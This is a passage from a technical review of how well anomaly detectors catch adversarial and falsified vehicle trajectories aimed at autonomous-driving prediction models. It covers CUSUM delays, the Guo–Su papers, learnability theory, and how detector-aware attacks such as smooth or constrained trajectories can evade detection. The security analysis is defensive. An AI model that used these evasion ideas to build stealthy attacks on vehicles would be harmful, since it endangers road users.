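At ten forecasts per second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so a threshold of log 36,000, or about 10.5, guarantees a mean of at least one hour between false alarms. The delay is about 10.5 / 0.5 = 21 steps, or 2.1 seconds. This threshold is higher than necessary. By a closer approximation, the mean is more than six hours, and a threshold of 8.6 would give one hour with a delay of about 18 steps.

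A rule that uses only the latest error would detect this change much more slowly than CUSUM. To average one false alarm an hour, the rule would need a threshold of about 5 metres, and after the change it would take 82 seconds on average for an error that large to occur. But if the mean error jumped to 6 metres, the single-error rule would be faster. It would usually raise an alarm at the first step, while CUSUM would need about three.

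A mean time to false alarm can also be misleading for a short trip. If false alarms occur at random, an hour apart on average, a 30-minute trip has a 39% chance of at least one. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, therefore limit the probability of any false alarm within a fixed period. They replace the average delay with latency, the delay that the detector exceeds with at most a chosen small probability. In the example, a threshold of 15.1 keeps the chance of a false alarm within an hour below 1% but raises the average delay to about 3 seconds.

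### Waiting for the true future

The 2.1 seconds exclude the time spent waiting to see how the observed vehicles actually move. Zhang and colleagues use forecasts that cover three seconds on Apolloscape, five on NGSIM and six on nuScenes. The vehicle can compute a forecast's full error only after that time has passed, so the total delay would be about 5 to 8 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers roughly 75 to 120 metres in that time.

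The example also assumes that errors are independent, but the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated. At ten forecasts per second, two successive three-second forecasts share 29 of their 30 future positions. If a car brakes unexpectedly, dozens of forecasts are wrong for the same reason, but the rule counts each error as new evidence. False alarms would therefore be more frequent than the formula predicts.

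The detector can remove the overlap by using only one forecast every three seconds. An hour then contains 1,200 errors, which lowers the threshold to 7.1, but the delay is about 14 errors, or 43 seconds. A practical detector's delay would probably be between 2.1 and 43 seconds. The theory is weaker for dependent data. For such data, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes lower bounds on delay, and rules that meet them, only in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare.

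### Three studies on driving data

Tongfei Guo and Lili Su co-wrote three papers that apply this approach to motion prediction. All three use the Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes datasets and the predictors GRIP++ and FQA. The papers describe their tests as distribution shifts but base those shifts on the attack method of Zhang and colleagues.

In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) found that a mixture of two Gaussians describes the errors fairly well, both before and after the shift. They ran 10,000 trials of each detector, with thresholds set to give every method the same mean time to false alarm. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, CUSUM had a worst-case average delay of 3 samples when given both distributions. The delay was 5 samples when given only the mean and variance of the shifted errors,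 and 8 when given only the means and variances of both. A rule that compares each error with a moving average took 15 samples, and a chi-square test took 50.

These delays depend on how fast the score rises after the change, and the paper gives conflicting values for this rate. For FQA on Apolloscape, the average gain is 0.20 per step in one table and 1.01 in another. With the paper's illustrative threshold of 7, the first value implies a delay of about 35 steps and the second about 7.

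The optimality proof for this detector assumes independent errors and full knowledge of both distributions. A developer can measure normal errors but can hardly know in advance how an attack or a snowstorm will change them. The team therefore offers a version that needs only a minimum shift $\kappa$ and replaces $f_1$ with the distribution of normal errors shifted up by $\kappa$. This version is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, provided the real change shifts the distribution of normal errors up by at least $\kappa$ without changing its shape, or is a mixture of such shifts.

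Choosing $\kappa$ too large can disable the detector. In one test with a true shift of 2.5, the detector worked with $\kappa = 1$ but failed with $\kappa = 5$ and $\kappa = 10$. In the Gaussian case, a true shift of $\eta$ gives an average gain per step of $\kappa(\eta - \kappa/2)/\sigma^2$, which is positive only if $\eta$ exceeds $\kappa/2$. This explains the failures, since for a shift of 2.5 the average gain is zero at $\kappa = 5$ and negative at $\kappa = 10$.

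Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, account for prediction errors that rise and fall even on normal trajectories. They found that these errors have a low mode and a high mode, with the high mode accounting for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and dataset. In one of their examples, neither the number of road users nor their speeds changed noticeably when the mode did. Their detector assigns each new error to the more likely mode, keeps a separate score for each mode, and adjusts each threshold to how much that mode's recent errors vary.

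For GRIP++, the new detector had a ROC AUC of 0.93 and a PR AUC of 0.11, compared with 0.87 and 0.05 for the 2024 method. A baseline with a ROC AUC of 0.48, no better than chance, had a PR AUC of 0.008, which suggests that about 1% of the test data were shifted. The new detector is far better than chance, but its precision is low at most detection rates.

Its delay was 11 to 13 steps, and its mean time to false alarm was roughly 2,200 to 3,000 steps. At two steps per second, that is one false alarm every 19 to 25 minutes for each car the vehicle monitors. Another table gives a false alarm rate of 0.034. Under the paper's definition, that would mean one false alarm every 29 steps, so the number presumably measures something else.

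Assigning the mode from the error may also help an attacker. If an attack raises errors to the level of the high-error mode, the detector may assign that mode, as if the traffic had become more complicated, and compare the errors with others that are just as large. The paper does not test this case separately. It says that the method keeps the formal guarantees of CUSUM, but those guarantees assume one fixed normal distribution. It cites a later paper for guarantees when modes switch, but that paper proves them for a different detector.

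*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes normal prediction errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches between low and high error with fixed probabilities. The estimated chance of switching at each step was 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway and 0.91 in areas with many pedestrians.

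The detector examines pairs of successive errors, $x_t = (e_{t-1}, e_t)$, because pairs also capture how often the errors switch. The sequences "low, high, low, high" and "low, low, high, high" contain the same errors in different pairs. The detector collects the pairs in blocks of 50 steps and compares each block $\hat\mu$ with a reference $\lambda$ from normal driving, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

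$$D^2(\hat\mu,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

$X$ and $X'$ are pairs from the block, $Y$ and $Y'$ are pairs from the reference, and $k$ measures how similar two pairs are. If the block and the reference have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. A cumulative score then adds $D - \zeta$ for each block, again with a floor at zero. The offset $\zeta$ allows for the discrepancy that normal blocks have by chance.

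This method can be used without knowing what the shifted errors will look like. The paper proves an upper limit on the delay and shows that the mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold. The proofs assume that the hidden Markov model is correct, that errors are independent once the state is known, that the reference is exact, and that the shifted errors differ from the reference by more than $\zeta$.

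In the experiments, the time to a false alarm may not grow exponentially with the threshold. The team set $\zeta$ to the average discrepancy of normal blocks, so the score's average gain in normal driving is zero. The score then drifts up and down at random, and the time to a false alarm grows only roughly with the square of the threshold. A larger $\zeta$ would pull the score back towards zero but slow detection.

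The detector had a ROC AUC of 0.93 on NGSIM, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on Apolloscape, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the 2025 method. At a detection rate of 95%, its false alarm rates were 24%, 31% and 39%. The average delay was 17.5 steps, which is shorter than one block, although the published algorithm checks its score only at the end of each block. Sliding windows, which the paper mentions in a table of computing requirements, might explain the short delay.

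The next table shows why delays from the three papers are not comparable. Its second row gives results for the same method, the 2024 detector with full knowledge of both distributions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE of GRIP++ on NGSIM, normal and shifted (m) | 4.35 / 7.89 | 7.29 / 9.24 | 0.73 / 1.82 |
| Delay of the 2024 detector (steps) | 3 | 12–19 | 36 |
| Delay of the paper's own detector (steps) | 3 | 11–13 | 18 |
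| Mean time to false alarm | Equal for all methods | 1,200–3,000 steps | "≈ 2", no unit |

The "≈ 2" could be a power of ten, as in the 2025 paper, which would mean 100 steps. But the 2026 paper also reports a delay of 16.7 steps at a value of "≈ 1". If that value is also a power of ten, false alarms would come every 10 steps, which is less time than the detector takes to detect a real change. The 2026 delays can therefore be used to rank the methods, but they do not show whether any of them is fast enough for use on the road.

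### Brief and sustained attacks

The attacks used in these tests are probably easier to detect than an attack driven by a real car. A single-frame attack optimises one history trajectory to spoil one forecast. The history for the next forecast covers mostly the same moments, but a second attack optimised separately may place the car elsewhere at those moments, in which case one car could not drive both trajectories. The 2024 study used single-frame attacks to produce its shifted errors. The 2025 study probably did the same, since its ADE figures for NGSIM match those that Zhang and colleagues report for single-frame attacks.

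A multi-frame attack has to mislead several successive forecasts with one set of altered positions, so Zhang and colleagues' three-second attack on Apolloscape, which covers six forecasts, raised ADE by only 142%, compared with 239% for a single-frame attack. The average deviation also fell, from 2.49 to 0.95 metres sideways and from 6.31 to 1.55 metres along the road.

We can apply these percentages to the worked example, in which the normal error averages 1 metre. At Apolloscape's two forecasts per second, the detector needs a threshold of 8.9 to keep false alarms one hour apart. A single-frame attack raises the error to 3.39 metres and adds about 1.9 to the score, far too little for an alarm. In the three-second attack, each error averages 2.42 metres and adds 0.92, so six forecasts add 5.5. The detector would usually miss this attack too, unless it lasted about five seconds. At ten forecasts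 per second, the score would pass its threshold within three seconds of forecasts, but much of the increase would come from counting the same error repeatedly.

Even a detector that needs only one error may respond too late. Apolloscape forecasts cover three seconds, so the vehicle can calculate the first complete error only as the three-second attack ends, when it may already have braked. Checking only the first second of each forecast would shorten the wait, but forecast errors tend to grow with time, so the early part contains less evidence of an attack.

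A sustained attack gives the detector more time to detect it if the vehicle observes the true motion. If a radio sender adds the same offset to every position it reports, the forecast and the positions reported later both contain that offset, so the calculated error may not rise. These detectors are therefore better suited to driven attacks and to sensor attacks that end while the vehicle can still see the other car.

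Even a persistent attacker may be in view for only a few seconds, and the score starts from zero for each new car. Averaging the errors of all nearby cars would give a longer record and reveal bad weather sooner, but it would hide a single attacker.

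## Whether detectors catch attacks they have not seen

Developers cannot collect examples of every attack in advance, so a detector also has to catch unseen attacks, meaning attacks of a kind that nobody used to build or tune it. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. An attack that badly misleads the predictor must depart from normal driving.
2. The detector's features register this departure.
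3. The detector's model of normal driving fits the roads where the vehicle operates.

If all three premises are true, any effective attack will receive a high anomaly score, whoever designed it, and ordinary traffic will not. Experiments support each premise under some conditions, but each has exceptions that an attacker could use.

### Effective attacks and normal driving

Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence that effective attacks depart from normal driving. They searched for adversarial trajectories in two ways, one using the predictor's gradients and the other only its outputs, and both produced trajectories with high variance in acceleration. This suggests that unsteady motion misleads predictors and isn't just a by-product of one search method. However, both searches shift the positions in a recorded trajectory, and shifts that differ from one position to the next make the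 motion unsteady whether or not they affect the forecast.

The strongest objection is that predictors also make large errors on ordinary driving. Zhang and colleagues found that, before any attack, average displacement error (ADE) was 31% higher in scenarios with an average acceleration above 1 m/s² than in calmer ones. Typical examples were turning at a junction and braking for a stop line, which none of the three predictors could foresee. An effective attack therefore need not be abnormal, because an attacker could cause a large error with a well-timed but ordinary stop. The attacker would have less control this way, since the error has to occur when the victim is nearby and in a direction that affects its plans.

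### What the features register

A detector can catch an unfamiliar attack only if the attack raises the anomaly score above a level that ordinary traffic seldom reaches. Research on images shows that unfamiliar inputs can fail to do this. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that the likelihoods of deep generative models cannot, on their own, identify inputs that resemble the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes a well-known case in which Glow, a normalizing flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gives photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore rate the house numbers as more normal than the training images.

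Part of the explanation is that the most probable point in a high-dimensional distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. For a flow's code $z$ of $d$ numbers, the Gaussian log density is

$$\log p_Z(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The log density of a code $z$ is highest at $z = 0$, but the average of $\lVert z\rVert^2$ for normal data is $d$. An Argoverse history has 40 coordinates, so a code of zero has a log density about 20 higher than a typical code, or nearly 500 million times the density. Yet almost no normal trajectory has a code near zero. If we ignore the flow's correction for stretching, a trajectory with unusually little variation could therefore be scored as extremely normal.

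The 2019 paper's remedy flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. It succeeded in many of the difficult cases, although results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. The experiments used images, so they do not show that density models fail on trajectories. But De Vita and colleagues saw a similar reversal on driving data, where unfamiliar movements often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones.

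Training a detector on labelled attacks can make it worse at detecting other attacks. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) trained detectors on normal data plus one class of anomaly, tested them on every other class separately, and compared them with a detector trained on normal data alone. In a dataset of radio signals, adding a training anomaly that resembled the normal signals raised the detection rate for that anomaly and a close relative from almost zero to more than 93%, but lowered the rate for two dissimilar anomalies by over 50%. When the training anomaly was very different from normal signals, the other detection rates hardly changed.

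Adversarial trajectories are slight alterations of real driving, so they resemble the first case more than the second. Learning to recognise one subtle attack could make a detector worse at recognising another. Training on varied attacks may not fully solve this. In a test on pictures of clothing, Ye and colleagues treated tops as normal and trained on both shirts and sneakers as anomalies. Detection improved for most other classes but fell for trousers, which were relatively unlike either training anomaly.

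Detectors trained on artificial anomalies can also miss unfamiliar ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, examined methods that train on outliers made by perturbing normal images, and found that they fail on certain unfamiliar datasets. A trajectory detector trained on random perturbations could likewise fail on an optimised attack.

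### A change of attack goal

Jiao and colleagues tested generalisation on trajectories by training classifiers on lateral attacks and testing them on random attacks, which aim for error in any direction. The table gives the ROC AUC and then the PR AUC for detecting random attacks. The figures in the middle column match the team's results for Argoverse 1.

| Input to the classifier | Trained on random attacks | Trained on lateral attacks |
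|---|---|---|
| Ten-number code without semantic labels | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.45 |
| Ten-number code with semantic labels | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.58 |
| Contrastive code | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.75 |

The code without semantic labels did well on a familiar attack but little better than chance on an unfamiliar one. Adding the labels made almost no difference on the familiar attack but prevented most of the drop in performance on the unfamiliar one. The labels tie part of the code to the driver's intention and the gap between vehicles, which may give the classifier less opportunity to learn details specific to lateral attacks.

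The contrastive detector remained the best, and its ROC AUC fell by only 0.04, but its false alarms increased sharply. At a detection rate of 80%, its F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70, which means its precision $P$ fell from 82% to 62%. At a fixed detection rate, the false alarm rate is proportional to $(1-P)/P$ for a given test set, so it nearly tripled if both tests used the same mix of normal and attacked trajectories.

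The reconstruction detector is not trained on any attacks, so its ROC AUC of 0.81 and PR AUC of 0.61 on random attacks serve as a baseline. After training on lateral attacks, the classifier using the semantic code had the same ROC AUC and a slightly lower PR AUC, so the labelled examples did not help it. The contrastive detector beat the baseline on both measures, so it did benefit from those examples.

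Classifiers generalised better from random attacks to lateral ones than the other way round. Those trained on random attacks still detected lateral attacks relatively easily. One possible reason is that a search for error in any direction also produces some sideways errors, whereas a search for sideways error seldom produces changes that make a car appear to speed up or slow down.

In these tests, an "unseen" attack differs from the attacks used in training only in its goal. Jiao and colleagues generated both kinds of attack with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly adjusts the positions in the direction that most increases the error and then pulls them back within set limits. Any trace this search leaves in a trajectory could help detect both kinds. The team also reports no test of a detector on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The results are good evidence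 that a detector can catch attacks with a new goal, but they don't show whether it can catch attacks generated in a new way.

### Six unfamiliar attacks in a simulator

A second experiment appears to show perfect generalisation. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from the 2024 VehicleSec symposium, Ying, Feng and colleagues trained detectors on two attacks that falsify vehicle tracks. In the first, a car approaching a traffic light falsely reports that it is slowing down, so that the signal controller keeps the light green longer than necessary. The second imitates counterfeit satellite-navigation signals that push a vehicle out of its lane. The sideways error starts at only a few centimetres and grows exponentially.

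Both training attacks are fairly sophisticated. The false slowdown comes from an optimisation that penalises hard acceleration, sharp changes of heading and unusual following distances. The resulting track must also stay within the limits of vehicle motion and keep a safe gap from the cars in front and behind. Simple plausibility checks would struggle to flag such a track.

The team defined 13 features describing speed, acceleration, heading and following distance, and let an automatic procedure choose the most useful ones for each classifier:

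| Classifier | Features chosen | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Average speed, average size of the heading rate, variation in acceleration, maximum acceleration | 7 of 203 | 1 of 145 |
| Decision tree | Average speed, variation in heading rate | 0 of 203 | 0 of 145 |
| Random forest | Average speed, variation in heading rate | 0 of 203 | 0 of 145 |

The support vector machine's accuracy on the two familiar attacks was therefore 97.7%. Ying and colleagues then tested all three classifiers on six attacks from VASP, an open-source simulator of attacks on vehicle communications:

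| Unseen attack | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Random position | 246 |
| Random position offset | 216 |
| High acceleration | 225 |
| Low speed | 225 |
| Braking from communication range | 990 |
| False emergency brake warning | 1,055 |

Every classifier detected all 2,957 trajectories. Ying and colleagues attribute this to a good model of normal driving, but the unseen attacks were probably easier to detect than the training attacks. A random position produces jumps that no car could make. False high acceleration directly changes two of the support vector machine's four features, and false low speed changes a feature that all three classifiers use. The paper does not describe any of the six attacks as optimised to resemble normal driving. It also leaves a comparison with simple plausibility checks to future work, so it is unclear whether detecting these attacks requires a learned detector.

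The reported 100% accuracy is a detection rate, because this test contained only attacks. A detector that raised an alarm for every trajectory would have scored the same. The only false alarm figures come from the first test, which used the same simulated stretch of road as the training data. Average speed may separate attacks from normal traffic on that stretch, but on a real road it also depends on the speed limit, the weather and congestion.

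The evidence is also weaker than the number of trajectories suggests, because the sample size for new kinds of attack is six. A detector that missed a third of all kinds would still catch all six randomly chosen kinds about 9% of the time, and the team did not choose these six at random from the 68 attacks in VASP. The classifiers also classified each trajectory only once it was complete, whereas a detector that protects a predictor has only the latest few seconds.

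### Normal driving on other roads

The third premise is that ordinary trajectories keep low scores when the vehicle enters a new area. There is some evidence that the methods work in different places. Jiao and colleagues obtained similar results on Argoverse 1, recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, and on Argoverse 2, which covers six cities. But the method had training data from each dataset, which is easier than using an already trained detector in a place it has no data from.

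De Vita and colleagues provide evidence against the premise. Their detector tended to give higher scores to scenes from unfamiliar cities and weather, as a detector of distribution shift should. If it were used to detect attacks, many of the alarms it raised on these scenes would be false because the drivers were behaving normally.

Extra false alarms also reduce the number of attacks a detector can catch, because its operator has to raise the threshold. The analysis by Ye and colleagues gives the size of this effect when scores follow Gaussian distributions. If benign scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, attack scores have mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the permitted false alarm rate is $1-q$, then

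$$\text{detection rate} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_0 + \sigma_0\,\Phi^{-1}(q) - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

In an invented example, benign scores average 0 and attack scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ROC AUC is 0.92, and at a false alarm rate of 5% the detector catches 64% of attacks. If scores vary more in a new city and both standard deviations rise to 1.5, the old threshold gives a false alarm rate of 14%. Raising the threshold to bring that rate back to 5% cuts the detection rate to 38%, even though the attacks are no more sophisticated.

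Local recordings can reduce this problem without examples of attacks. But they have to include unusual, benign driving, such as detours around roadworks, which is scarce in any dataset.

### When unfamiliar data can be detected at all

Learning theory offers a more general answer to whether normal examples are enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider an algorithm $A$ that receives $n$ normal examples $S$ and outputs a rule for separating normal from abnormal data. Detection is learnable if

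$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

$R_D$ is the average loss on a mixture $D$ of normal and abnormal data, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from. The same limit $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every mixture under consideration, so with enough normal driving data, the detector should come close to the best available rule for whichever attack occurs.

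Fang and colleagues prove that, for any non-trivial set of detection rules, no method can reliably learn the best rule from normal data alone if the possible mixtures of normal and abnormal data are unrestricted. The difficulty arises when the two kinds of data overlap. Suppose a slight wobble appears in 2% of normal trajectories and 60% of adversarial ones. Flagging the wobble makes fewer mistakes overall than ignoring it if more than about 3.2% of trajectories are adversarial, but more mistakes if attacks are rarer. Recordings of normal driving don't show how common attacks are or how often adversarial trajectories wobble, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule is better.

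Removing the overlap is not sufficient either. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) compared several assumptions. They distinguish cases where a sufficient number of normal examples can be fixed in advance from cases where the algorithm will eventually have enough, but nobody can predict when.

| Assumption about normal and abnormal data | Learnable eventually? | Number of examples known in advance? |
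|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and normal or abnormal data have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex with a density | Yes | No |

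Without a gap or some other structure, an input between two recorded examples could be unrecorded normal driving or an attack. With a gap, no abnormal input can be within $\tau$ of a recorded example, so the detector can accept every input that close and flag everything else. As recordings accumulate, the accepted region covers more of normal driving.

For driven attacks, $\tau$ would have to be less than 0.2 metres, because the attacks of Zhang and colleagues still worked when they could move no position in a real trajectory by more than that. A detector that accepted only inputs so close to a recording would need an enormous collection of recordings to cover ordinary traffic. Other features, such as accelerations, might separate normal and adversarial trajectories better, but some normal trajectories change acceleration as often as the attacks do, which suggests some overlap there too.

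The theory is more favourable to detecting crude falsified tracks. Random positions are far from anything a car can do, which leaves a wide gap between false and real tracks, so Ying and colleagues' perfect scores on that attack are unsurprising.

These theorems concern guarantees that cover a family of attacks, so a detector without a guarantee may still catch most of the attacks it encounters. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real datasets have favourable properties and because benchmarks may contain average cases. The second reason offers little reassurance, since an attacker can look for the worst case.

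### A test of generalisation

A convincing experiment would change one condition at a time, so that a drop in performance had an identifiable cause. Researchers would train the detector on attacks and driving that exclude the held-out condition, then test it only on that condition:

| Held out | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Attack method | Attacks from a search that uses only the predictor's outputs | Attacks from a gradient-based search, then from methods that do not alter recorded trajectories |
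| Goal | Attacks that cause sideways error | Attacks that fake braking or hide a real lane change |
| Predictor | Attacks on GRIP++ and FQA | Attacks on Trajectron++ |
| City | Five of the six cities in Argoverse 2 | The remaining city |
| Sensor noise | Tracks from one set of sensors and tracking software | Tracks from another set |

The results of Zhang and colleagues help identify which unseen attacks would be hard for a detector to catch. Their gradient-based attacks needed smaller alterations than attacks that used only the predictor's outputs, so a detector trained on the larger alterations would face a harder test on the smaller ones. The predictors they attacked also differ in their weaknesses. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, while a change to any position can affect Trajectron++. When the team applied attacks built for the other two predictors to Trajectron++, the error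 was only about 16% of what those attacks had caused on their original targets. Attacks optimised for Trajectron++ may therefore alter trajectories in a different way.

In the city and noise tests, benign and adversarial trajectories must come from the same place and pass through the same sensors and software. Otherwise the detector could score well by recognising the new city or the noise. As a control, each test should also include harmless alterations of the same size as the attacks.

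Researchers should choose the threshold before the test, using only benign trajectories from the training conditions, and then report the detection rate and the false alarm rate. For a target false alarm rate of 1%, about 9,500 independent benign trajectories would be enough to estimate the actual rate to within 0.2 percentage points. Cars in the same scene influence one another, so the number of separate scenes matters more than the number of cars. Researchers should also run every test on a detector trained only on normal driving. If it catches more of the held-out attacks at the same false alarm rate than the detector trained on labelled examples, then training on those examples has made detection of unseen attacks worse.

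After the separate tests, a final test should hold out all five conditions together, because a real attacker may use a new method against an unfamiliar predictor in a new city. The main result should be the lowest detection rate across the tests, with the average as background. A detector that catches 90% of attacks in four tests and 20% in the fifth averages 76%, but an attacker who discovers the fifth condition will escape detection 80% of the time.

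## Attackers who make their trajectories look normal

A detector-aware attacker chooses a trajectory that misleads the predictor and keeps the anomaly score low. This differs from an unseen attack, which is new to the defender but may come from an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. A detector-aware attack can also be of a familiar type. For example, even if a detector has trained on thousands of fake lane changes, an attacker can look for one that it misses.

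Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of trajectories that the attacker could produce in place of an ordinary trajectory $x$. If a trajectory $x'$ causes harm $h(x')$ and has anomaly score $s(x')$, and the alarm threshold is $\tau$, the attacker's problem is

$$H(\tau) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} h(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') < \tau.$$

$H(\tau)$ is the residual harm, meaning the worst outcome an attacker can cause without raising an alarm. Harm can mean forecast error or something closer to an accident, such as how hard the victim brakes. A lower threshold leaves the attacker fewer trajectories to choose from, so it can reduce residual harm, but it also tends to cause more false alarms.

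A detection rate on a fixed set of attacks can hide large differences in residual harm. In this invented example, the attacker has three trajectories to choose from, and both detectors raise an alarm at a score of 0.5:

| Trajectory | Forecast error | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 m | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 6 m | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 2 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |

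Both detectors catch every attacker who ignores the detector, because these attackers choose the first trajectory. An attacker who accounts for the detector can still cause a 6-metre error against detector A, but only a 2-metre error against detector B.

Researchers usually have to estimate residual harm by searching for attacks. If they find an undetected attack that causes a 4-metre error, the residual harm is at least 4 metres. A failed search proves much less, because a better search might succeed.

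### What existing tests let the attacker know

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of their defences. One defence smooths the trajectory before prediction, so they applied the same smoothing during the attack search to find trajectories that would still mislead the predictor. They do not state whether the search also accounted for the detector.

The attack does not seem to have taken the detector into account. The search maximised prediction error, and none of its constraints limited the variance of acceleration, which the better of the two detectors measures. The paper's explanation of how the attacker adapts also covers only the smoothing. The 88% detection rate therefore probably measures performance against attackers who ignored the detector.

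This attacker was otherwise realistic. The main experiments assumed that the attacker knew how every nearby car would move, but in a test on 75 Apolloscape scenarios, an attacker who had to predict those movements still caused 95% as much error.

Jiao and colleagues describe an attacker with full access to the predictor, but the attack's objective does not include the anomaly score, so their results also apply to attackers who were not trying to avoid detection. Both detectors use neural networks whose outputs change smoothly with the input, so an attacker with access to them could probably optimise against them as well as the predictor.

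PercepGuard is an exception, since its designers did test attackers who knew about it, but it does not protect against driven attacks.

### More realistic attacks

Since 2022, researchers have tightened the constraints on adversarial trajectories, mainly so that a real car could drive them. The tighter constraints also tend to remove the jerky motion that simple detectors rely on.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) alters a car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, so that every trajectory obeys a model of vehicle motion. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a simulated car follow a misleading path and limits how quickly its steering can change. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) aims for motion that resembles human driving. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) also constrain what the attacking car does after the forecast. *DTP-Attack*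 keeps the altered trajectory as close as possible to the original.

| Attack | Main constraint | Reported effect | Evidence that the motion looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Acceleration and curvature within vehicle limits | ADE up 70% to 85% | Viewers judged 4.4% of trajectories to break traffic rules |
| Yin and colleagues | Gradual changes in curvature and a smooth return to the recorded path | ADE up 120% on average | Acceleration never above 1.8 m/s² |
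| *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* | Penalty on curvature and on changes in curvature | Success rate above 87% | Claim of greater stealth |
| Schumann and colleagues | Vehicle limits on both past and future motion | ADE from 0.12 to 0.25 m or more | Average acceleration of 0.9 m/s², against 0.5 normally |
| *DTP-Attack* | Closeness to the recorded trajectory | 41% to 81% success in faking a manoeuvre | Average position changes of 0.12 to 0.45 m |

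Cao, Yin, Schumann and their colleagues did not include a detector in their main experiments, and neither did *DTP-Attack*. The abstract of *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* claims that anomaly detectors can easily identify earlier attacks, but it gives no detection rate for those attacks or for the paper's own. The evidence that these attacks are stealthy is therefore mostly that the changes are small or the motion is smooth.

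Small changes can be easy to detect if they make the motion jerky. *DTP-Attack* sets no physical limits during its search, but it counts a faked manoeuvre as a success only if the result satisfies a model of vehicle motion. The search requires only feedback on whether each attempt worked. Keeping a detector's internal calculations secret may therefore offer little protection if an attacker can find out which trajectories raise an alarm.

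Smooth motion is a more serious problem for simple detectors. About 28% of the trajectories that Yin and colleagues produced have a maximum acceleration of 0.37 m/s² or less. If that maximum covers all directions, the variance of their acceleration cannot exceed 0.14 m²/s⁴. Measurement noise of 5 centimetres alone produces a larger variance, so these attacks would be hard to separate from noise with a variance threshold.

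*EL-Attack* (2025) could evade detectors based on reconstruction. It creates attacks by altering the compressed code inside an adversarial autoencoder, the type of model that Jiao and colleagues use to reconstruct trajectories. Because a decoder produced these attacks, a detector with a similar decoder might reconstruct them accurately and give them low anomaly scores. The abstract reports success rates 4.0% and 15.2% higher than those of the best earlier attack on two predictors, but it reports no test against reconstruction-based detectors.

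### When a weak search makes a defence look strong

Cao and colleagues repeated the attack of Zhang and colleagues with vehicle limits they considered more accurate. For the predictor AgentFormer with a map, ADE was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 metres under the original attack, and 1.88 metres under the attack with the new limits. A defender might conclude that enforcing realistic motion removes almost all the harm.

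But the team's own attack raised ADE to 3.39 metres without breaking the curvature limit. The older search had missed the harmful trajectories that the limits allowed.

The corrected limits matter most at low speed, when a trajectory can have gentle acceleration and still be impossible to drive. The nuScenes limit of Zhang and colleagues allows a sideways acceleration of 0.94 m/s². At a speed $v$ of 1 m/s, a car could stay within that limit $a$ on a bend of radius

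$$\frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{1}{0.94} \approx 1.1 \text{ metres},$$

although an ordinary car needs about 5 metres to turn. Between 9% and 14% of the original attack's trajectories broke the curvature limit that Cao and colleagues used, so a detector that checks curvature would catch some attacks that an acceleration check misses.

The comparison may also overstate the harm of the newer attack, because Cao and colleagues let it change the car's current position and speed. When they required these to match the original recording, ADE rose only to 2.23 metres. This matters because, as Schumann and colleagues explain, most studies measure error against the path the car followed in the original recording. If an attack leaves the car unable to follow that path, the forecast may correctly predict a different one, and the study would still count it as an error.

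Schumann and colleagues therefore required the car's later motion to stay close to the recorded path as well. They attacked Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, in which an autonomous vehicle was approaching from the opposite direction. The table shows attacks that aimed to maximise ADE:

| Constraint on the attack | ADE (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted collision rate |
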